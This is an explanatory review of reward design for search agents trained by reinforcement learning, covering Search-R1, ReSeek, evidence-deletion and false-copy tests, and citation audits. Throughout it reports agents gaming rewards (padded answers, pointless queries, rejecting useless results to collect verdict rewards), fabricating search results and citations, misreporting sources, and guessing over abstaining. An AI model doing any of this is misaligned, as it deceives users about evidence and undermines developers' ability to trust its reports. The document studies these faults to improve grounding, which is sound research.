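# Reward shaping for evidence-grounded answers in search agents trained by reinforcement learning

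## How search agents are trained and what counts as a supported answer

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results, then answers or searches again. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents once and gives them to the model, which writes an answer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe the difference as one of control, since the agent chooses when to search and how to word the query, and can change course after a bad result. Developers first produced this behaviour with hand-written prompts or by training models to imitate example transcripts. Since 2025 many have used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

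The usual reward depends only on whether the agent's final answer matches a reference answer. The agent gets the same reward whether it read the right document, recalled the fact from its original training, or guessed correctly. Researchers have therefore tried to redesign the reward so that unsupported answers earn less.

### One question from start to finish

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) print a rollout, which is a complete attempt at a question, by an agent they trained. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. Answering it takes two steps, or "hops": finding the singer, then finding the birthplace.

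The agent reasons about what it needs and searches for "Curious fragrance information". The search returns a Wikipedia passage on the perfume, which names Britney Spears. The agent reasons that it now needs her birthplace and searches for "Britney Spears birthplace". A passage from her article gives McComb, Mississippi. That is enough to answer, but the agent also searches for McComb and gets a passage about the city's county, population and founding. It then answers "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference. A model that Jin and colleagues trained without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

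The model writes each search query between two special tags. When the closing tag appears, the software pauses the model, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the top three passages into the text before the model continues writing. The rollout ends when the model writes an answer between answer tags or uses up its action budget, which Jin and colleagues set to four. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a prompt to rethink. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes essentially the same loop.

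### Turning an answer into a training signal

Search-R1 became the standard recipe largely because it requires so little. It uses an outcome reward, which is computed only from the final answer. The reward is based on exact match, so it is 1 if the answer string equals the reference after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues did not add a reward for good formatting or train a separate model to judge quality. They trained on questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

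A rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text that the search engine returned, and training should apply only to the model's text. Jin and colleagues therefore masked the retrieved passages when computing the training loss. Without the mask, the average exact match of their 7-billion-parameter model across seven datasets dropped from 0.431 to 0.343. Retrieval-augmented generation with a model of the same size scored 0.304. The agent also issued more searches as training went on, although the reward had no term for searching. An outcome reward therefore teaches a model to search, at least when searching is the best way to get answers right.

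Jin and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO by default, which trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model, and which *ReSearch* (2025), a parallel project, adopted from the start. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with each other. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, gets the advantage

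$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage sets how strongly training makes that output more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative).

Suppose four rollouts attempt the Curious question:

- Rollout 1 is the one described above. It scores 1.
- Rollout 2 never searches and answers "Houston". It scores 0.
- Rollout 3 finds both of the right articles but answers only "McComb". Exact match gives it 0, unless the list of accepted answers happens to include the short form.
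- Rollout 4 finds the perfume article, skips the second search and names the wrong town. It scores 0.

The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 0.75, and dividing by four and taking the root gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. Rollout 1 therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Some implementations divide by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which makes it 0.5 and the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. (The same division also rescales any penalty a designer adds for wrong answers.)

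Under this scheme, every token the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage (*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, 2026). Rollout 3 made two excellent queries, but training discourages them as much as it discourages the blind guess of "Houston". Rollout 1 made a pointless third search, and training encourages it as much as the search that found the birthplace. Over thousands of questions, some of this averages out because useful queries appear more often in successful rollouts. But *PBSD* (2026) calls the final reward a weak and noisy signal about each turn, and the problem gets worse as rollouts get longer and their turns more uneven.

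In GRPO, if every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however different the rollouts were. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes four rollouts that all answer "1945" and all earn a reward of 1. One cites two independent sources, another cites three pages that all trace back to a single origin, a third retrieves conflicting evidence and ignores it, and the last cites the conflicting evidence as if it agreed. If these four formed a GRPO group with exact match as the only reward, they would produce no update.

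Reward shaping adds terms to the main reward to guide what the agent learns on the way to its goal. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages. In a short first stage, the agent received 0.5 for issuing at least one query and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not its answer was right. The second stage dropped the search bonus, rewarded word overlap with the reference answer, and subtracted 2 for broken formatting. Without the first stage, the paper's Llama model stopped searching and answered directly.

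A model can raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which is known as reward hacking. Song and colleagues ran into this when they rewarded any answer that contained the reference string. The model began writing long, padded answers that included the string somewhere. The search bonus has a similar weakness, since a useless query earns the same 0.5 as a useful one. A designer who wants to reward *supported* answers has to specify precisely what the reward term should measure.

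### Four properties of a supported answer

If the agent had to answer the Curious question in a sentence with a citation, it might write, "The singer behind Curious comes from McComb, Mississippi [2]." Document [1] is the perfume article, [2] is the Spears article and [3] is the article on McComb. Four separate things could be true of this sentence.

1. The answer is correct. It matches the reference.
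2. The documents support it. Document [1] links the perfume to Spears and [2] gives her birthplace, so together they entail the answer.
3. The citation points to a supporting document. Here [2] does most of the work, though a strict grader would want [1] as well.
4. The agent relied on that document. It took "McComb" from [2] and did not simply remember it.

People often treat these as one property, and they come apart easily.

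An answer can be correct without support. Rollout 4 could have skipped the second search, remembered McComb and scored 1. Something close to this appears among the Search-R1 transcripts. The question is whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. The agent finds Henry's date of birth, in 1949. Two searches return the same passage about Hoyer, with no birth date in the excerpt that Jin and colleagues print. The agent nevertheless reports having found the date December 7, 1973, and picks Henry, which is right and earns full reward. (The printed excerpts are shortened, so the date may have stood in a part they omit.)

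A supported answer can also earn no reward. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the agent retrieved a passage describing a self-titled album often known as "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer", but the reference answer was "The Blue Album", so it scored 0. A word-overlap reward would also have been 0. A supported claim is one that the retrieved documents state or entail. It can still be false, because a retrieved page can be wrong.

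One way to track support that takes little computation is to check whether the answer string appears in the search results. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) records this for each rollout, separately from whether the final answer was correct. The check is only approximate. For example, document [3] contains "McComb, Mississippi" but doesn't mention Spears.

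That same document shows how a supported answer can carry a bad citation. If the agent had written [3] instead of [2], the evidence would still be in its context, but the reader would be sent to the wrong page. Such errors are common in long reports. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several agents search, take notes and assemble a cited report. In the best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. Most of the errors arose in the agent that assembles the final report. In about 70% of that agent's errors, its inputs supported the content but the citations were missing or incomplete.

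Reliance is the hardest property to establish. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. Its output is identical to that of a model that read the document first.

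Since the output looks the same either way, they tested for it by appending a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four words, to a different document and running the model again. With Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for cited answers, the citation moved to the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

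Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control run in which they planted nothing, and applied it to search agents. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved its citation this way for 14.0% of its cited claims on Natural Questions, and for 2.9% to 14.8% across four datasets. The test found no difference beyond chance between the base model and Search-R1 or ReSearch, which were both trained from it. A third agent, R-Search, was 3 percentage points worse on one dataset. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so the test could have missed a smaller improvement.

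Khan and Bhuyan switched off searching and gave every model the same five passages, so their result may not carry over to an agent that chooses its own. Also, once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably just following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but did not check cases by hand to settle it. The test still shows that citations follow surface wording more than they should, so a correct citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

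### Forms of hallucinated evidence

When these properties fail, the agent may present evidence that the search did not return, or may misrepresent what the evidence contains. This can happen in several ways, which require different checks.

The crudest failure is inventing a document. During training, Song and colleagues found models writing text between the tags reserved for search results without having issued a query. A program can detect this by comparing the rollout with a log of what the search engine returned, and the formatting penalty in *R1-Searcher* covers it.

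When an agent misreports a real document, a log doesn't help, and only a grader that reads the source can catch the error. In another Search-R1 transcript, the agent is asked about the winner of a particular season of *The Rap Game*, a television contest, and correctly works out that it needs season 2. Its next search returns an article on Chandra Davis, who won the second season of a different show, *Flavor of Love*. The agent then reports that Davis won *The Rap Game* and bases its answer on that. Hirsch and colleagues found a more worrying version in TrajectoryKit, the weakest of their three systems, which repeatedly attributed precise, fabricated statistics to real sources that did not contain them.

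A citation added after the answer is written is a borderline case. The document exists and may well support the claim, which would satisfy a reader who checks it. But the citation falsely implies that the answer came from that document.

Finally, a claim may have no source at all. The Search-R1 agent was asked which award a book-length expansion of the article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist for. It searched three times, but the passages it retrieved were about the article itself, and none of them, as printed, named an award. It answered "National Magazine Award", while the reference answer was the Pulitzer Prize. Admitting that it had not found the answer would also have scored 0, so guessing could not lower its score.

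Papers use the word "hallucination" for different failures. Wallat and colleagues reserve "hallucinated attributions" for references to documents that do not exist. Lin and colleagues use "factual hallucinations", which concern whether a statement is true. Hirsch and colleagues define a hallucination as a sentence that an agent's own inputs do not fully support, and they count missing or incomplete citations separately. By their definition, an agent hallucinates when it recalls a true fact from memory, but not when it accurately repeats a fabrication it received from another agent. Hallucination rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

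## What a reward for correct answers alone leaves unsupported

A designer needs to find out which fault the agent has before changing the reward, because guessing when the evidence is missing requires a different remedy from citing the wrong page. In 2026, researchers published tests for such faults that involved removing the evidence or surrounding it with false copies, planting an answer's wording in an irrelevant passage, and tracing the sources behind answers already judged correct.

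Each test result should be compared with the agent's result on the same question with nothing altered, and with the base model's result on the same test before reinforcement learning. Several failures that appear to result from the reward are already present in the base model.

### Deleting the evidence

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tests what an agent does when the answer has been removed from the corpus. It uses the same copy of Wikipedia and the same search limits as Search-R1. The test set has 1,114 multi-step questions, each with a known passage that states the answer (the primary passage).

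Wikipedia often repeats a fact elsewhere, so hiding that one passage isn't enough. Yang and colleagues therefore queried the retriever with the question, with the article's title plus the answer, and with the passage itself, then hid every related passage in the top 30 results that revealed the answer. They repeated this for up to four rounds and dropped any question for which they could not confirm that the answer was fully hidden. The agent should abstain on the remaining questions, and the prompt allowed it to.

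Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained it with the Search-R1 recipe, its abstention rate fell to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps in three separate runs.

The reward makes this almost inevitable. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lists refusal among an agent's possible final outputs, but an outcome reward gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer. If three rollouts abstain on a hard question and a fourth guesses correctly, the advantages are the same as in the Curious example, so training encourages the guess and discourages the abstentions. If the guess is wrong, the group produces no update. An abstention can never get a positive advantage, so training can only discourage it.

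On seven ordinary question-answering datasets, the same training raised average exact match from 28.8% to 36.5%. The base model attempted about 70% of the questions, with an answer precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct) of 41.1%. The trained model attempted about 98%, with a precision of 37.2%. Out of every hundred questions, the trained model gave roughly 8 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones, but a developer who tracks only exact match would see only the gain in correct answers.

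The drop from 47% exaggerates what the model lost. Every model Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 points less often when they left the evidence in place than when they deleted it. Some of the abstentions with the evidence in place were reasonable, because an agent can fail to find a passage that exists. Still, the base model was not very good at detecting missing evidence, and training mostly removed a general tendency to abstain.

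How often an agent abstains also depends on its prompt. Search-R1's own prompt doesn't mention abstaining, and with it the released agent abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions. With a prompt that allowed abstention, it abstained on 36.6% of them, and on 30.2% when the evidence was intact. Khan and Bhuyan gave Search-R1 fixed passages and told it to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in them. It declined more often than its base model, on 42% of Natural Questions against 30%. They suspect it declined because it tends to search again and couldn't do so here. Allowing abstention in the prompt doesn't protect a model during training, though, since the falls that Yang and colleagues measured happened under such a prompt. It is sensible to run the deletion test with the prompt the agent will have in use, and to report abstention with the evidence intact alongside the result.

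### Surrounding the evidence with false copies

An agent can also go wrong when the evidence is available. Yang and colleagues left the primary passage in the corpus and added short passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer without support. A language model wrote up to eight paraphrases of each false claim. For comparison, the researchers made a second set by swapping the correct answer into the same text, so that a passage's style would not reveal whether it was true.

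One question asks when the person for whom William Flannery was an architect entered the publishing business. That person is William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887, but the planted passages give 1890. Search-R1 searched for Flannery, got three of the planted passages, and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

Yang and colleagues counted how often the copies overturned an answer that the agent had got right on the unaltered corpus. In their main comparison, one false copy overturned 29–48% of those answers. Eight copies overturned 58–73% across five base models and seven released search agents. These percentages describe a minority of the test set, because the questions are hard and the agents in the main comparison answered only 17–26% of them correctly on the unaltered corpus.

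Yang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning amplifies the problem, but their evidence is mixed. With eight copies, Search-R1 lost 66% of its correct answers, compared with 61% for its base model. Exact-match training raised the share lost from 62.5% to 71.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using a larger model didn't help, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 63%. The outcome reward seems to leave an existing weakness in place and sometimes make it slightly worse.

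Eight true copies raised accuracy to 48–57%, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Both kinds cut Search-R1's searches from about 2.5 per question to 1.9, which helps to explain what goes wrong. The agent stops when it finds a passage that states an answer, whether or not the answer is right. This does little harm in an ordinary training corpus, where nobody has planted false claims.

### Failing to find the evidence, or failing to believe it

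Those early stops matter because they keep the primary passage out of the agent's context. The model that Yang and colleagues trained on exact match retrieved the primary passage in 72% of runs with one false copy, but in only 31% with eight. It adopted the false answer in 34% of the runs that retrieved the passage and 82% of those that didn't. With eight copies, these rates imply that about five in six of the overturned answers came from runs that never retrieved the primary passage.

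Two other agents showed the same pattern. With eight copies in the corpus, the three agents adopted the false answer in 25–34% of runs that had retrieved the primary passage, compared with 27–39% with one copy. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. That conclusion is generous, since the agents still adopted the false answer in at least a quarter of the runs where they had the primary passage. Those runs may also have been on easier questions.

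In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues made agents search when they would otherwise have stopped. Raising the limit from four searches to eight had no effect, because Search-R1 still stopped after about two, so they required at least three. The share of all runs that reached the primary passage rose from 13% to 30%, but the eight copies still overturned 55.5% of the previously correct answers, and accuracy was only 11%. Yang and colleagues report that agents in these forced runs often searched for the false answer to confirm it, and sided with the copies even after retrieving the primary passage. Finding the evidence is therefore the larger problem, but agents can still discount it once they find it.

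Filtering the search results has the opposite limitation. A method called TrustRAG groups similar passages and discards suspicious clusters. It cut the share of overturned answers for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model from 58.8% to 22.8%. Accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 9.4%, since removing false copies doesn't fetch the missing passage. In the Flannery example, the filter removed the copies and the agent then abstained, although the article on Hearst was still there to find. A reward that scores only how the agent uses what it has retrieved would leave this part of the problem alone. (Yang and colleagues' own training, which pays extra for retrieving the primary passage, brought the eight-copy figure down to about 29%.)

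### Tracing the sources of correct answers

Real search results often repeat a claim in this way, although the test with eight planted copies was artificial. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed the service's own correctness check, so an outcome reward would have given each one the full reward.

Each answer went through a series of checks that stopped at the first failure. First, the main claim had to cite a real, relevant document. Next, at least two cited documents had to support the claim. Those documents then had to trace back to at least two independent origins, so two news sites reprinting the same agency report would count as one. Later checks covered conflicts between sources.

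| Where the answer failed | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation for the main claim | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages with one common origin | 85 | 33.2% |
| Overlooked a conflict between sources | 32 | 12.5% |
| Later checks | 27 | 10.5% |
| Passed every check | 85 | 33.2% |

In total, 112 of the 256 answers (43.8%) failed one of the first three checks. Checking only whether an answer has citations would miss most of these failures. It would also count three copies of one report as three pieces of evidence, much as the agents did with the planted passages.

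However, 43.8% is not the share of *unsupported* answers, because a claim that rests on one good source is supported, and for many questions one authoritative page is enough. Only the 23 answers without a valid citation clearly lack support. The agent also cannot cite a second origin if its search returned only one, and Zhao and colleagues note in their later training experiments that no truthful answer can pass the independence check in that case. A designer who finds many failures on this check should therefore look at the retrieved documents before blaming the answers.

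The audit covers one service, and the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But the same weakness appeared when Zhao and colleagues had other models answer the 256 questions using the same retrieved documents. Qwen3-8B failed one of the first three checks on 70.1% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 52.4%. These rates are not directly comparable with Yuanbao's because nobody had filtered the new answers for correctness.

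Accuracy figures from AI laboratories measure whether claims are true, not whether the cited sources support them. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5 in August 2025, puts incorrect claims at 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 12.7% for the older o3. A correct claim with an irrelevant citation would not count against either model.

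### Planting the answer's words in another passage

An answer can pass all of these checks and still cite a page that had nothing to do with producing it. The planting test addresses this. Khan and Bhuyan's Heath Ledger example came from an automated procedure that they ran on thousands of claims, with searching switched off:

1. The model answers a question from five fixed passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
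2. A program picks four consecutive words from one of those sentences, choosing the four with the most characters.
3. It appends them to a passage that the answer did not cite, and runs the model again with the same prompt.
4. It finds the sentence in the new answer that most resembles the original, and checks whether that sentence now cites the altered passage.

The passage that the model originally cited stays in the context throughout, so the model has no need to cite a different one.

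Any change to the input might move a citation, so Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate from their control run. In the main version of the test, that rate is always zero because the control input, which lacks the four words, is identical to the original. With random sampling turned off, the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence.

The control matters more in another version, which planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere, but so did 100% of the unaltered answers, because the program had chosen the passage from those they cited. Without the control, a developer could easily mistake the first figure for a severe fault.

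In the main version, the citation moved to the altered passage at these rates:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch show no clear pattern, as expected, because neither agent's reward depends on its citations. R-Search's 3-point disadvantage is on RAGTruth. It is also higher than the base model on the other three datasets, though not significantly, and none of its differences were significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage from an unrelated question. R-Search's reward also gives credit for intermediate search steps, but this did not improve its citations either.

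The test could have missed a substantial improvement. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 points below the base model to 4.2 points above it, so the data are consistent with training having cut the rate from 14% to 8%.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the test during training and penalizing the agent whenever a citation follows the planted words. They did not train an agent this way.

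### Asking for citations when there is nothing to cite

These tests check for faults that remain after training for correct answers. Training may also make models invent sources, because an answer with references looks better to a grader who doesn't check them. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using preregistered hypotheses and analyses. The models had no search tool, so the study concerns references produced from memory.

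Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, a third about real but obscure works, and a third about works that do not exist, for which any citation had to be wrong. Twelve models answered every question. They came from three model families, each at four stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and final release.

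Each model was given four versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The last version was included because a longer answer has more room for references, real or not.

Among models trained beyond the pretrained stage, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% under the neutral prompt to 74% when the prompt asked for citations. The share was 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer, so length explains a small part of the rise. Among raw pretrained models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, but they seldom cited anything. After Naboulsi added three more models, the later-stage models still showed the rise, but the one raw pretrained model among the three also fabricated more when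 asked for sources.

Naboulsi expected fabrication to increase most on obscure real works, where a reference exists but the model probably cannot recall it. That result would have tied fabrication more closely to reward, but the prediction did not hold. Fabrication on obscure works rose from about 5% in the pretrained models to 57% in the final ones, and it rose about as much on well-known works. With fifteen models, the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

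The timing also counts against a simple reward-hacking explanation. Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning and about 17 times higher after each of the two later stages. Most of the rise therefore came before preference training or reinforcement learning began. Models may have learned to comply with requests for references, including requests they cannot meet. Naboulsi accepts that possibility and concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could establish the cause.

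The direction of the difference is more certain than the exact percentages. A language model with web access judged most of the citations, and the whole checking process was right about 72% of the time, after weighting, on 150 citations that Naboulsi checked by hand. The model's most common mistake was calling a real citation fabricated. Under the original analysis plan, before a correction to the checking process, the figure for answers to the citation prompt was 57% instead of 74%, still well above the neutral prompt's 32%.

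Naboulsi also built a deliberately naive grader that scored answers on the number of citations and how plausible they seemed, without checking whether the works existed. It rated the final models' answers above the pretrained models' answers 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance, so the grader's preference was mostly due to citation count. A reward built the same way would encourage an agent to add references, whether or not they were real.

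## Setting the penalties for accepting and rejecting retrieved documents

An agent can go wrong well before it writes a citation, by treating a useless search result as evidence. Search-R1's reward has no term for that mistake. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, added one. After every search, their agent has to declare whether the result was useful, and it loses twice as much for accepting a useless result as for rejecting a useful one. (*ReSeek* later appeared at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference.)

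The two-to-one ratio raised accuracy a little. But other groups have since trained agents with the opposite ratio, or with no penalty for wrong verdicts, and those agents also improved. The right ratio seems to depend mostly on what the agent does after it accepts a document.

### How ReSeek scores a verdict

ReSeek keeps Search-R1's training questions, corpus and four-turn limit. One round of training works like this:

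1. The agent issues a query, and the search engine returns three passages.
2. The agent writes "Yes" or "No" between two special tags. This verdict is the judge action.
3. The prompt ties the next move to the verdict. After a No, the agent must search again and must not answer. After a Yes, it answers if it has enough information and otherwise searches again.
4. A reranker, which is a model built to score how relevant a text is to a query, compares the search result with the reference answer. A score threshold of 0.7 separates useful results from useless ones.
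5. The agent earns 0.3 if its verdict matches that label. It loses 0.6 for a false acceptance and 0.3 for a false rejection.

The reranker judges passages using the reference answer, but the agent has to learn to predict that judgment from the question and the passages alone. The agent also gives a single verdict on all three passages, so it can't accept one and reject the other two.

Li and colleagues also describe a filter that removes a result from the context when the verdict is No. The agent then plans its next step from the earlier history alone.

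### The confidence needed to accept

The three published values imply a minimum confidence for a Yes. The calculation below derives it from those values, not from measurements of the trained agent.

Let $p$ be the probability that the reranker labels the result useful, $m$ the reward for a right verdict, $a$ the false-acceptance penalty and $r$ the false-rejection penalty. The expected reward for accepting is $pm - (1-p)a$. For rejecting, it is $(1-p)m - pr$. Accepting pays more when

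$$p > \frac{m+a}{2m+a+r}$$

With ReSeek's values, this is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. Equal penalties of 0.3 give 0.5. Reversing ReSeek's penalties, to 0.3 for a false acceptance and 0.6 for a false rejection, gives 0.4.

Suppose the agent is 55% sure that a result is useful. Under ReSeek's values, accepting it earns −0.105 on average and rejecting it earns −0.03, so the agent should reject it. With equal penalties, accepting earns +0.03 and rejecting earns −0.03, so the agent should accept it.

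Doubling the false-acceptance penalty raises the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.6, because the 0.3 reward for a right verdict counts on both sides of the comparison. A designer who wanted the agent to accept a document only when it was at least 80% sure would have to raise that penalty to 2.1, keeping the other two values the same.

The calculation also ignores what the verdict leads to. A Yes allows the agent to answer, and a correct answer has its own reward. Suppose that reward is 1, as in Search-R1, and the agent is on its last turn with a result that it thinks is 40% likely to be useful. Going by the verdict alone, rejecting is better by 0.30. But rejecting also means giving up the chance to answer. If the agent has more than a 30% chance of guessing correctly, it does better to accept a result that it doesn't believe in and then guess. The threshold of 0.6 therefore holds only where the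 verdict doesn't decide whether the agent may answer. (A similar threshold governs whether the agent should answer at all, and it depends on the price of a wrong answer.)

### What changed when the ratio changed

Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of the agent with each of the three settings and measured exact match on eight datasets. All three settings gave a reward of 0.3 for a correct verdict.

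| False-acceptance penalty | False-rejection penalty | Threshold (calculated) | Average exact match | 2WikiMultiHopQA | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.298 | 0.059 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.038 |

The three settings rank in the same order on all eight datasets, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but the differences are small. Over five training runs of the full system, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.004. Li and colleagues don't report this for the other two settings. If those vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.006. The gap of 0.010 between the first two rows is then less than two standard deviations, and the gap of 0.019 between the first and third rows is more than three.

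Comparing the first and third rows is also fairer, because the two penalties add up to 0.9 in both. The setting with equal penalties has a lower total, so it differs from ReSeek in the size of the penalties as well as the balance between them.

Another ablation separates the effect of the judge action from that of its reward. Search-R1 scored 0.288. Adding the judge action without rewarding correct verdicts raised the score to 0.297, and adding the reward raised it to 0.312. Together with the table, these scores suggest that a reward with equal penalties adds only about 0.005 to an unrewarded judge action, and that the reverse asymmetry is no better than no reward. Most of the benefit of rewarding verdicts would then come from the asymmetry. However, a version with no reranker scored 0.259, which is well below Search-R1 and hard to reconcile with the 0.297 for an unrewarded judge action.

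The source of the label matters about as much as the ratio. When Li and colleagues replaced the reranker with a check for the answer string in the retrieved text, the average fell to 0.301, even though that version also penalized false acceptance more heavily. With a different reranker, the average was 0.311.

The gains were uneven. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, ReSeek did worse than Search-R1 at both model sizes, scoring 29.8% against 31.9% with 3 billion parameters and 38.2% against 41.4% with 7 billion. These gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also compared their larger model with HiPRAG, another search agent from 2025. ReSeek was slightly ahead on average (42.3% against 41.5%) but behind on 2WikiMultiHopQA (38.2% against 42.8%) and HotpotQA (38.9% against 45.9%). These results weaken the case for ReSeek's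 stated advantage, which is recovering from mistakes in multi-step questions.

### No count of hallucinated evidence

Li and colleagues interpret the ablation as evidence about hallucination, arguing that on complex questions, keeping irrelevant context from building up matters more than finding every useful document. They say the heavier penalty in the version that checks for the answer string discourages the agent from "hallucinating" evidence.

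Exact match can't show whether an agent accepts fewer useless documents, because it doesn't measure whether the documents support the answer. An agent could raise its exact match score while accepting just as many useless documents, or accept fewer without changing its score.

The rest of the appendix, which covers topics such as formatting errors, response time, larger models and the choice of training algorithm, doesn't measure hallucinated evidence directly either. The closest measure is in the main text, where Li and colleagues classify the effects of verdicts as positive, negative or normal. They count 40–50% as positive across twelve settings and usually fewer than 25% as negative.

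But the positive category includes any Yes that leads to a correct final answer, so an agent that accepts a useless passage and then answers from memory could count as a success. It also includes every No on a result that lacks the answer, whatever the agent does afterwards. The negative category covers a Yes followed by a wrong answer, which could mean the agent accepted a useless result or misread a good one. These faults need different remedies. A designer would want the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for each of the three settings, and the training program must compute both to assign the reward.

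The test set FictionalHot gives some indirect evidence. To build it, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 replace the real people and works in existing questions with invented ones and write matching encyclopedia articles, which were added to the corpus. A model that answers without searching gets 0.1% of the questions right, so a correct answer almost certainly came from a retrieved document.

ReSeek scored 0.059 here, compared with 0.045 for equal penalties, and this score varied by only 0.002 between runs. This is the best sign in the ablation that unequal penalties improve the use of evidence. ReSeek still got about 94% of these questions wrong, and the score doesn't measure how many of those wrong answers were made up.

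### Earning reward from useless searches

Correctly rejecting a useless document adds 0.3 to the reward, the same as correctly accepting a useful one. Suppose again that a correct answer adds 1. An agent that finds the evidence in its first search, accepts it and answers correctly gets 1.3. An agent that first makes two useless searches and rejects both results, then does the same, gets 1.9. An agent that makes three useless searches and rejects all three results gets 0.9 without answering.

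Li and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per step, which barely changes these totals. The agent can collect them without good judgement, because if the reranker labels more than half of the results useless, an agent that always rejects gains more reward from its verdicts than it loses.

Li and colleagues respond to this concern with one failed rollout. The question describes a deep-water fishing boat with many baited hooks, and the answer is longline fishing. The agent, which could take up to ten turns, reworded its query four times, found only other kinds of boat, and stopped at the fourth turn with a wrong answer. Li and colleagues argue that an agent seeking verdict rewards would have used all ten turns, and that stopping early shows that this agent weighed its chance of success against the drawbacks of further steps.

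One rollout is weak evidence for that, and this one has another explanation. The training set-up in the appendix allowed four turns, so an agent that had learned to use every available turn would also stop at the fourth. In the reward as described, the 1% discount is the only penalty for each step. The agent also guessed after finding nothing relevant, which the judge action should prevent, since the prompt forbids answering after a No.

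The experiment on turn limits provides a better defence. Raising the limit from two turns to four increased ReSeek's score from 28.0% to 31.2%, but Search-R1's only from 28.8% to 29.1%. ReSeek's third and fourth turns were therefore useful on average, whatever else the reward encouraged. Li and colleagues could settle the question by reporting how many searches the agent makes after it already has the evidence it needs.

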